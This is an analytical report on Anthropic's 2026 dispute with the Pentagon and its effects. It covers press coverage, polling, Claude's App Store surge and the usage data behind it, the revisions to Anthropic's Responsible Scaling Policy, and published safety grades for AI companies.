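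The amendment was an improvement, but it applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended. Criticism of the deal probably helped prompt the amendment, since it was made three days after the deal and addressed a specific objection. OpenAI presented it as clarifying its existing principles.

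OpenAI also opposed labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk. It said it had told the government so and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Separately, 38 people who work at major AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment would discourage experts from discussing AI's dangers openly.

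Most other groups that filed briefs in Washington also supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, former military service secretaries, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. AFPI says it filed the only brief for the government. Many of Anthropic's supporters were defending free speech or limits on executive power, so their support is weak evidence of what they thought of its safety practices.

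### How the press framed the dispute

Some coverage presented Anthropic as defying a powerful government. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is standing up to the US Department of War*, for example, praises the refusal in its headline and centers on Amodei's own statement. Readers who saw only headlines like this could easily have concluded that Anthropic refused to work with the military.

In his statement, Amodei boasted that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and wrote that the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Scientific American asked whether a company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe could hold its ethical lines once its most powerful tools were running inside those networks. This question is harder for Anthropic than most of those the government raised, because the company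 could not see whether the military respected its limits.

Other coverage accepted the Pentagon's view that a private company shouldn't constrain the military. After the September ruling, Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, wrote that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) uses "blacklisting", which suggests punishment, while ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) uses the official term, "designation".

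Politicians encouraged people to see the dispute in partisan terms. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defence spending, called the company's two limits "commonsense policies" and said vast majorities of Americans support them (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

In a message to staff that leaked on March 4, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He apologized for the tone the next day and said the message didn't reflect his considered views. By then the press had a story about two rival executives, which was easier to follow than the differences between the contracts.

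### What the polls found

Americans were more willing to support company limits in general than limits on military use. In a poll of 1,976 adults that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, ran with Morning Consult, 67% said companies have a responsibility to set limits, but only 53% would let them restrict military use. The margin of error for a random sample of that size is about two points, so the gap is too large to be chance. ITIF receives funding from technology companies and generally favours light regulation, and a finding that people want companies to set their own limits suits that position.

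The 53% figure may be consistent with Coons's statement. He was talking about whether people support the two limits, while the poll measured opinion on the company's role in setting them. Someone can oppose mass surveillance and still think Congress should be the one to prohibit it. Pollsters could separate these opinions by asking half their respondents whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance, and the other half whether a supplier should be able to forbid it.

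Alvarez and colleagues found in mid-March that fewer than half of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, so many poll respondents must have been hearing about the dispute for the first time. Their answers may therefore depend mostly on how the pollster summarized it. "Refused to let the military use AI for mass surveillance" and "tried to restrict lawful military operations" both describe what Anthropic did, but polls using them would probably get very different results.

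Change Research, a firm that mostly works for Democratic and progressive clients, polled 1,541 registered voters between March 8 and 12. Trump had already attacked Anthropic by then, and the company was just filing its lawsuits, so voters could easily have been answering based on what they thought of Trump. Republicans and Democrats gave Anthropic nearly equal Harris scores, but that doesn't rule this out, because Harris had collected most of those ratings before Trump's order.

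### Was the refusal a costly signal?

The refusal was costly in CSET's sense because backing down after its public statements would have embarrassed Anthropic in front of its customers and staff. Amodei had publicly said that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. On February 27, Anthropic added in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that no amount of intimidation or punishment would change its position.

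Spence's test is harder to pass. The refusal passes only if it would have been too expensive for a company that didn't care about surveillance or autonomous weapons. Losing the contract alone probably wasn't expensive enough to show that. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, whereas Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

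These figures come from Anthropic, which needed to show serious harm to win its case, though the government didn't rebut them. Its actual losses were probably much smaller, because Lin blocked the penalties within a month. The government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. Anthropic also gained attention and goodwill, and Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store.

The strength of the signal, though, depends on what Anthropic expected when it refused. Hegseth had spelled out the threats two days earlier, and Anthropic could hardly have counted on a favourable judge or a surge of downloads. It could have expected some admiration from its staff and from people who already cared about AI safety. An insincere company would have valued that admiration too, but probably not enough to risk billions for it.

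OpenAI's deal strengthens the case that Anthropic was sincere. It showed that a company could accept "all lawful purposes", announce its own red lines and keep the Pentagon as a customer. A company interested only in money and appearances would have found a similar deal attractive. Anthropic might not have been able to get the same terms, but it had already given up most of its other restrictions and could have accepted vaguer language on the last two.

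However, the severity of the punishment may not reflect the consequences of the commitment alone. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic mainly for criticizing it in public. In his memo recommending the designation, Michael complained that the company had used the negotiations for its "own public relations". If Lin is right, a company that refused the same terms quietly might have lost the contract and little else. Going public made the refusal much more dangerous for Anthropic, but the company could not have received public credit for it otherwise.

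The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic meant these two limits, but much weaker evidence that it will keep its other promises, such as those about how thoroughly it will test a new model or whether it would delay one. In the same week, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy.

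## What Claude's first place in the App Store showed

On Saturday, February 28, 2026, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store for the first time. Digiday's *In graphic detail* suggested that the contract Anthropic had given up might be "the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". The dispute very probably caused much of that weekend's surge. But Claude had already been climbing for a month and kept gaining users well into the summer, so the dispute doesn't fully explain its rise.

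### From 124th place to first

Claude ranked 124th in the App Store on January 28, according to the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). It started to rise in early February, when Anthropic began promoting its first Super Bowl ads. The commercials mocked OpenAI's recent introduction of ads for free ChatGPT users and said Claude wouldn't have ads.

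The campaign increased Claude's downloads. *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (Ariel, 2026) reports estimates from another analytics firm, Appfigures, that Claude had about 63,000 downloads a day in mid-January, 116,000 once Anthropic started teasing the ads, more than 170,000 on the day of the game (February 8) and 225,000 on February 17. Over the week of the game, Claude's downloads were 211% higher than in mid-January, while ChatGPT's were down 2% and Gemini's 12%, so the increase didn't come from a general rise in interest in chatbots. Ariel published on February 20, a week before Trump's order, so the later surge couldn't have influenced the analysis.

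Other estimates of the ads' effect are smaller. ContentGrip's *Claude's no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT*, also citing Appfigures, reports that downloads rose 32% after the game and Claude moved from 41st place to seventh. The 32% figure compares the three days from the game onwards with the three days before it, when the teasers had already raised downloads. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic's Claude 11%* cites the bank BNP Paribas for an 11% increase in daily users.

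Claude didn't climb steadily from there. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude stayed in the top ten after the Super Bowl, but Lee reports that it jumped more than 20 places between February 22 and February 28, so it was outside the top 20 on the 22nd. It then held first place for at least four days. *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was back in first place by March 9.

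### What the weekend's figures mean

The most repeated number from that weekend is the 295% rise in US uninstalls of ChatGPT on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. Saturday's uninstalls were therefore 3.95 times Friday's. Sensor Tower didn't publish the actual count, which is needed to work out what share of ChatGPT's users left.

Lee contrasts the 295% with an average "9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days ("DoD" here means day-over-day, not the Department of Defense). The 9% is the average daily change in the number of uninstalls, not the share of users who normally delete the app. If 9% of users left each day, ChatGPT would lose about 94% of them in a month. A positive average also doesn't mean that uninstalls were growing. If they rise by 50% one day and fall by a third the next, they are back where they started, but the average change is about 8%.

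Lee also gives a less quoted but more useful figure. From February 28 to March 3, daily ChatGPT uninstalls averaged 200% above the previous 30 days, or three times the normal level. The reaction was real, but the extra uninstalls over those four days equaled eight days of normal uninstalls, which presumably get no press coverage.

The 775% jump in one-star reviews on Saturday was also smaller than it sounds. They rose another 100% on Sunday and 480% on Monday, when they passed 5,000. Working backwards from 5,000 gives about 860 on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and 50 on Friday, so Saturday's increase was probably fewer than 400 reviews. Monday brought many more, though organised campaigns can produce thousands of reviews quickly.

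ChatGPT's daily active users in the US fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday. Much of that was probably the ordinary weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school. Lee also reports a fall of only 2% from the previous week, but that comparison uses Monday, February 23, so even the 2% may be partly a weekend effect.

Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. Its daily users grew more slowly, by 12% on Friday, 5% on Saturday and 8% on Sunday. In-app subscription revenue rose 28% and then 25%, so at least some people were interested enough to pay.

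Lee also points out that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. On Monday, March 2, during the backlash against ChatGPT, Claude's worldwide daily users rose 10% and ChatGPT's rose 3%. Given the difference in size, ChatGPT would have added about 18 times as many users as Claude that day.

### Where the measuring firms disagree

All these figures are estimates, and the firms that produce them sometimes disagree even on the direction of a change. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's US downloads fell 5% on Sunday, March 1, while Similarweb, whose estimates Digiday published, put the change at a 3.67% rise to 312,210. Given this disagreement, Similarweb's exact-looking count doesn't deserve much confidence.

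According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT's US downloads rose 14% on Friday and fell 13% on Saturday. Lee links Saturday's fall to OpenAI's deal, but it only returned downloads to about Thursday's level. By Sunday they were roughly 6% below that level.

The firms agree more closely on how the two apps compared. Similarweb estimated 185,510 downloads for Claude on March 1, up 69% in a day but still far behind ChatGPT. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), the March edition of a monthly brief, also shows ChatGPT ahead in US downloads on February 28 and March 1. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude overtook ChatGPT on March 2. Claude therefore seems to have led Apple's chart for two days while ChatGPT was still getting more US downloads, probably because Apple's chart leaves out Android phones. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that on Monday, Claude was fifth on the Google Play store and ChatGPT was second.

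Appfigures' and Apptopia's estimates for February seem further apart. Appfigures expected Claude to finish the month with about 5 million downloads. Apptopia counted 7.4 million in March and called that nearly triple February's total, which implies a February total of around 2.5 million. Both could be right, because Apptopia was counting US downloads and Appfigures was probably counting worldwide. But combining Appfigures' February figure with Apptopia's March figure would suggest that Claude's downloads grew by half, when on Apptopia's figures alone they nearly tripled.

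### Why people downloaded Claude

Apptopia and Appfigures also disagree about the cause. Ariel credited the Super Bowl ads for February's growth. Apptopia acknowledged in its March brief that downloads accelerated as the dispute intensified, but concluded that Claude's success was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns". Its main evidence was that Claude was losing fewer of its users. In August 2025, 55% of them stopped using the app within the period Apptopia measured, the highest share of any chatbot in its data. By February 2026 the share had fallen to 36%, the largest improvement of any app.

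Other evidence also suggests that people liked the product. In January, Claude's daily users were already spending an average of 34.7 minutes in the app, longer than any rival's users, according to Apptopia data in Fortune (2026). A new model, Opus 4.6, then came out around the time of the Super Bowl.

Apptopia's argument is a good explanation of how Claude got close enough to the top of the App Store for the dispute to put it first. Claude had about 200,000 downloads a day by late February, and doubling that produced about 400,000. On Appfigures' estimates, doubling mid-January's downloads would have produced only about 126,000 a day, fewer than Claude got on the day of the Super Bowl.

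But product improvements are a poor explanation for downloads doubling in two days. A new feature for importing memories from other chatbots may have helped, but mostly by making switching easier for people who already wanted to. The churn figure is little help in explaining the surge, because it ends in February and most of the new users arrived on the last day of that month or later. Improvements to Claude also wouldn't normally lead people to leave one-star reviews for ChatGPT.

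Apptopia's next brief better supports the idea that the dispute drove Claude's growth than its first one did. Claude's daily US users rose 167% from February to March, and Tom Grant, Apptopia's vice president of research, said this "looks like a step function, not a trend line". Gradual product improvement usually produces a steadier rise.

Paid installs are harder to assess because Apptopia didn't say how much Anthropic spent or when. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) shows that advertising brought very little traffic to Claude's website. Anthropic could still have bought a lot of ads for the app, and it would have been sensible to buy more while Claude was in the news.

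The Super Bowl ads were three weeks old by the end of February, so they are unlikely to have caused a sudden jump on their own. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Claude was also the top free iPhone app in six other countries, including Germany, Norway and Switzerland. Relatively few people there watch American football commercials, though some would have seen the ads online. In the US, the ads and the dispute probably reinforced each other, because many people would have learned Claude's name from the ads and then got a reason to try it from the news.

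Some people were also leaving ChatGPT for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic. The QuitGPT boycott began in January, before OpenAI announced its February deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that people on social media were citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political fund supporting Trump. Anyone who switched to Claude because of that donation wasn't rewarding a safety commitment. The Pentagon deal then gave the boycott's supporters a second reason to leave. The campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, according to the person who runs it, and a Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes.

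QuitGPT claims 2.5 million signatures, about 0.3% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, and people who signed didn't necessarily close their accounts. Alberto estimated that if 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4% of its revenue target of around $30 billion.

ChatGPT's share of the US market had been falling long before any boycott. Alberto reports that it fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2% and Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. Those gains were unrelated to any stand against the Pentagon.

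People also seem to have been more angry at OpenAI than newly impressed by Anthropic. The analytics company Pulsar scored how positive online discussion of each company was, and Digiday published the results. After OpenAI's deal, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. People who post about AI companies aren't typical of the public, but the pattern is consistent with Sensor Tower's download data. Sensor Tower found that Gemini's US downloads also grew faster than usual that weekend, although Google wasn't involved in the dispute.

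The dispute and OpenAI's deal best explain Claude's sudden jump at the end of February, given when it happened, the anger at ChatGPT and the similar jumps abroad. Claude was already near the top before then, which is best explained by the ads and a better product. No published data show how many downloads each factor caused.

### How much of it lasted

Claude's use grew after people installed it, whereas it should have collapsed within weeks if they had installed it only out of curiosity or to make a point. The table gives Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of daily users among the leading chatbot apps in the US. The January and April figures come from Apptopia's May brief.

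| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

Claude's share reached about 17% in May. By August it had fallen to 14.4%, according to Apptopia's September brief, but Apptopia had by then added Meta AI to the comparison, which lowers every other app's share. In the same brief, Claude's downloads were 57% below their March high. Its daily users were also 12.4% below their June peak, but chatbot apps overall had lost 13.9% of theirs since May, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app.

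Similarweb's worldwide figures show a similar pattern. Rijo reports that monthly visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April and have stayed between 947 and 969 million since May. The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%. But Similarweb's data end in August, so the six-month figure can only include people who joined by about February, before most of those who came because of the dispute.

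ChatGPT doesn't seem to have suffered much worldwide. Sensor Tower (2026) reports that its app reached a billion monthly users in May. Appfigures estimated 56 million downloads in January, and its *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* (2026) gives 55 million for March and 53 million for April. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the world market had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May, against 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, but an app can lose share while gaining users if the market is growing.

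Most people who took up Claude kept ChatGPT. Apptopia's June brief found that 65.8% of Claude's US app users also used ChatGPT in May, up from 58.3% in January. If the newcomers had mostly been boycotting OpenAI, that share should have fallen. They may have used ChatGPT a bit less, though. Apptopia's July brief found that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. In the three other pairings it studied, people who tried a new chatbot spent more time in their old one.

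Apptopia's figures are not fully consistent. Apptopia also found that 3.7% of ChatGPT's users used Claude in May. If these are the same people as the 65.8%, Claude had only about 6% as many users as ChatGPT, but the shares of daily users imply more than 40%. Claude's users may open the app more often, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Surveys of random samples provide a useful check on these figures.

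Epoch AI, a research group, worked with the polling firm Ipsos to ask US adults which AI services they had used in the past week:

| Survey dates | Adults using Claude weekly | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| March 3–5 | 3.0% | 2.4–3.6% |
| March 13–15 | 4.4% | 3.7–5.2% |
| April 3–5 | 4.3% | 3.4–5.4% |

Epoch tested whether Claude's use was trending upward and got a p-value of 0.0448, which means a trend this strong would appear by chance about 4.5% of the time if use weren't rising. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant rise. But if researchers test ten services and none has changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests are independent. Epoch acknowledges that Claude's result would not be statistically significant after a correction for ten tests. It considers the correction unnecessary because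 it had specified the Claude test in advance, which is reasonable, but the evidence is still fairly weak.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. The first survey began three days after Claude reached first place, so the 3.0% may already include some of the surge. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2025) is hard to compare because it used a different pollster and weighted its results to represent registered voters. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) covers the right period, February 17 to 23, but it measured whether adults ever use Claude (6% do) rather than whether they used it in the past week.

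Edison Research at SSRS, another polling group, does have an earlier baseline. PPC Land (2026) reports that weekly use of Claude rose from 4% of adults in early February to 9% in mid-May, and that the share who had heard of it rose from 21% to 42%. The increase in use is too big to be sampling error. But the baseline survey ran from February 5 to 9, around the Super Bowl, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the ads and the dispute. Nearly every chatbot also grew over the same months. Gemini rose from 25% to 38%, ChatGPT from 36% to 43% despite the boycott, and DeepSeek from 1% to 4%, which was proportionally faster than Claude's growth.

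Results from different surveys shouldn't be treated as a single trend. If they were, Edison's 4% in early February and Epoch's 3.0% in early March would suggest that Claude lost a quarter of its users just as it reached the top of the App Store.

Epoch and Ipsos surveyed another 2,015 adults from October 9 to 11. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes this survey as the first wave of a monthly tracker and warns that changes in wording, such as "past 7 days" instead of "past week", may affect the answers. The survey is therefore more useful as a baseline for the next controversy than as a measure of the lasting effects of this one.

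Claude has become especially popular with young people. Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation* cites YouGov data showing that the share of Gen Z adults who would consider using Claude rose from 14.2% to 28.1% in the second quarter of 2026. In a separate YouGov survey of people who had recently used generative AI, 10.6% of Gen Z preferred Claude to other tools, compared with 1.4% of baby boomers and older people. ChatGPT was far ahead among Gen Z, at 44.4%.

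People became more willing to consider Claude between April and June, after the height of the dispute, and Search Engine Journal attributes the rise to Claude's lack of ads and its new products. Being willing to consider a product is also different from trusting its maker.

### How to test the effect of the dispute

Researchers would need a baseline from after the Super Bowl but before Hegseth's ultimatum on February 24. SSRS surveys people twice a month and ran a wave from February 20 to 23, so it could compare that wave with early March. But each wave has only about 1,000 people, and a pollster would need about 6,700 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in weekly use from 4% to 5%.

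Anyone measuring the dispute's effect would also need to estimate how Claude would have grown without it. Other chatbots are a poor comparison because some people who left ChatGPT went to them. It would be better to compare places where the dispute got a lot of coverage with places where it got little, provided that Claude had been growing at a similar rate in both and that Anthropic hadn't advertised more in one of them. Anthropic's records of its daily ad spending and the source of each install would help show how much of the surge it paid for.

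Even a convincing estimate of the dispute's effect wouldn't show that people were rewarding a safety commitment, because they might have been reacting to the publicity or to Trump. To separate these motives, researchers could randomly assign people to read about Anthropic's refusal, about an equally public clash between an AI company and Trump over something like taxes, or about a new Claude feature. They could then offer everyone a choice of chatbots and check which ones people were still using three months later.

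## Weakened pledges and published safety grades

On February 24, 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei an ultimatum over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. The change hurt Anthropic's reputation among a fairly small group of specialists, but four days later Claude was first in the App Store, which suggests that most people don't follow AI companies' promises closely.

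### The old promise and the new one

Anthropic's original policy grouped the safeguards it required into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, was for models that could, for example, help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It combines filters that block dangerous answers about chemical and biological weapons with better protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of the model.

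Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet its own safety procedures. By May 2025, Anthropic had specified that if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, it could use stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. If another model in training turned out to be at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training until" it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

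Anthropic's old policy already had an escape clause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency". In the second version, Anthropic widened it so that the company could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

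Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) retains a promise to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which the February version defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
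- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, or in which Anthropic can't tell whether any are. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which keeping a promise to pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic did commit to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do.

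### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

Anthropic mainly argued that one company can't make AI safe by pausing development on its own. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it said, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

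Anthropic (2026) also described practical problems. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were out before longer laboratory trials finished. Some of the strongest security measures might be impossible without government help, and the government was more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

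Williams and Freund report another reason, which doesn't depend on guesses about competitors. The old policy gave Anthropic a motive to overlook danger, because finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Outsiders couldn't see how borderline a judgment was, so they would have had trouble telling whether self-interest had influenced a finding that a model hadn't yet crossed the threshold.

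Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, accepts much of this. He thinks it is better to drop a promise openly than to break it quietly later, and he writes that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to pause purely because it once said it would. But he complains that people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support the company or work there. When a critic in an online discussion complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

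Hubinger's defence is that he said only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, never that they wouldn't move. The policy's text did always allow revisions. But if a company can revise a promise whenever it becomes hard to keep, the promise barely binds it, and Anthropic benefited from people believing its promise was firmer than that.

Mowshowitz also points out that the new policy allows Anthropic to cross a threshold first, while the old one only allowed it to follow a reckless competitor across. The escape clause tends to obscure this substantive change.

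Williams and Freund were initially negative about the change but came to mildly favour it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they value the two replacements: a public roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months in which Anthropic explains why it went ahead with its models. But they worry that the company is "grading its own homework". They also think an actual pause would have alarmed governments in a way that Anthropic admitting to high risk in a report will not.

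### Plenty of coverage, little reaction

Mowshowitz writes that almost all mainstream coverage described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, and cites a Wall Street Journal headline to that effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Indian outlet Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* described the change similarly. Most reports also gave Anthropic's side, usually by quoting its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

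Some accounts made the old pledge sound firmer than it was. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* describes it as a promise never to train a system unless Anthropic could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate, but omits the stopgaps and the escape clause.

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* connected the change to the Pentagon's pressure. Apart from the suggestive timing, there is little evidence for a connection. The pause rules had nothing to do with surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal set under the new system on February 19, five days before Hegseth's ultimatum. Engadget also quotes Chris Painter, director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He liked the emphasis on transparent reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits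 justifies one small risk after another.

PC Gamer ran two fair headlines that could give readers opposite impressions of Anthropic. In one, it praised the company for standing up to the Department of War. The other was *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

There is little sign that users or customers cared about the revised policy. Claude kept gaining users through the spring, and Slashdot's story about the change drew only 81 comments. No pollster seems to have asked the public about it. Harris was collecting reputation ratings at the time, but its results combine answers from before and after February 24. Morning Consult found Anthropic's net trust slightly higher in April than a year earlier.

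The change may still have done some harm, because the Pentagon dispute could have hidden a modest loss of trust. It makes sense that the dispute got the bigger reaction, because a refusal to help with mass surveillance is much easier to grasp than a change in the conditions for delaying a model that doesn't exist yet. Mowshowitz himself gave Anthropic credit for the dispute. He has more hope for companies taking a particular stand now than for promises to take one later.

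### Revisions and a delay later in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, not all in the same direction. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy didn't cover. Later that month, it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees help choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In May, it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

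In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond the two listed. The policy also requires the company to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But Anthropic now has to give the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance as before.

A more technical change in July may matter more. Anthropic decided that a model hasn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. If AI doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, progress would stay level, so the model wouldn't count as "highly capable", and neither the promises to delay nor the automatic outside review would apply. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture a dramatic acceleration,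 which is sensible, but few people outside the company could check the estimate.

Anthropic's new Risk Reports have produced at least one embarrassing disclosure. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August edition revealed an 11-month gap in the bioweapon filters and downgraded a verdict Anthropic had reached in February. This counts in favour of self-reporting, since outsiders would otherwise have had little chance of learning about the gap. It also shows that Anthropic described its safeguards too favourably in February.

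On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what people intend). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said the delay could grow if the company wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

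In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period "in a way that is importantly costly". A six-week delay is a weak test of whether it would. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading earlier in November, rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do much damage. The rise isn't good evidence that they liked the delay, because rumours had circulated all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and these could also have moved the price.

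The announcement followed weeks of criticism from the company's former natural allies. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares started trading. They mostly objected to the use of AI to build more capable AI, a bigger issue than the policy's wording.

### Scoring the White House commitments

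Few people will compare successive versions of a 20-page policy, so the public depends on others to check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is one of the more systematic attempts. The researchers turned each of the eight 2023 commitments into specific criteria, searched for public evidence that each company had met them, and awarded points only where they found it.

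"Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored sixteen companies on how well their publicly disclosed behavior met those commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

A zero here means that a company had published nothing that earned a point. Its security might still be excellent, and it has some reason to withhold details that could help attackers. The scores are therefore better evidence about openness than about safety. They do show that companies made a public promise without giving the public a way to check whether they were keeping it.

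### The AI Safety Index

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from public documents, test results and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Seven experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

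The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six areas, taken from the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. "Existential safety" covers plans for keeping control of AI systems much more capable than today's.

| Company | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
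| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

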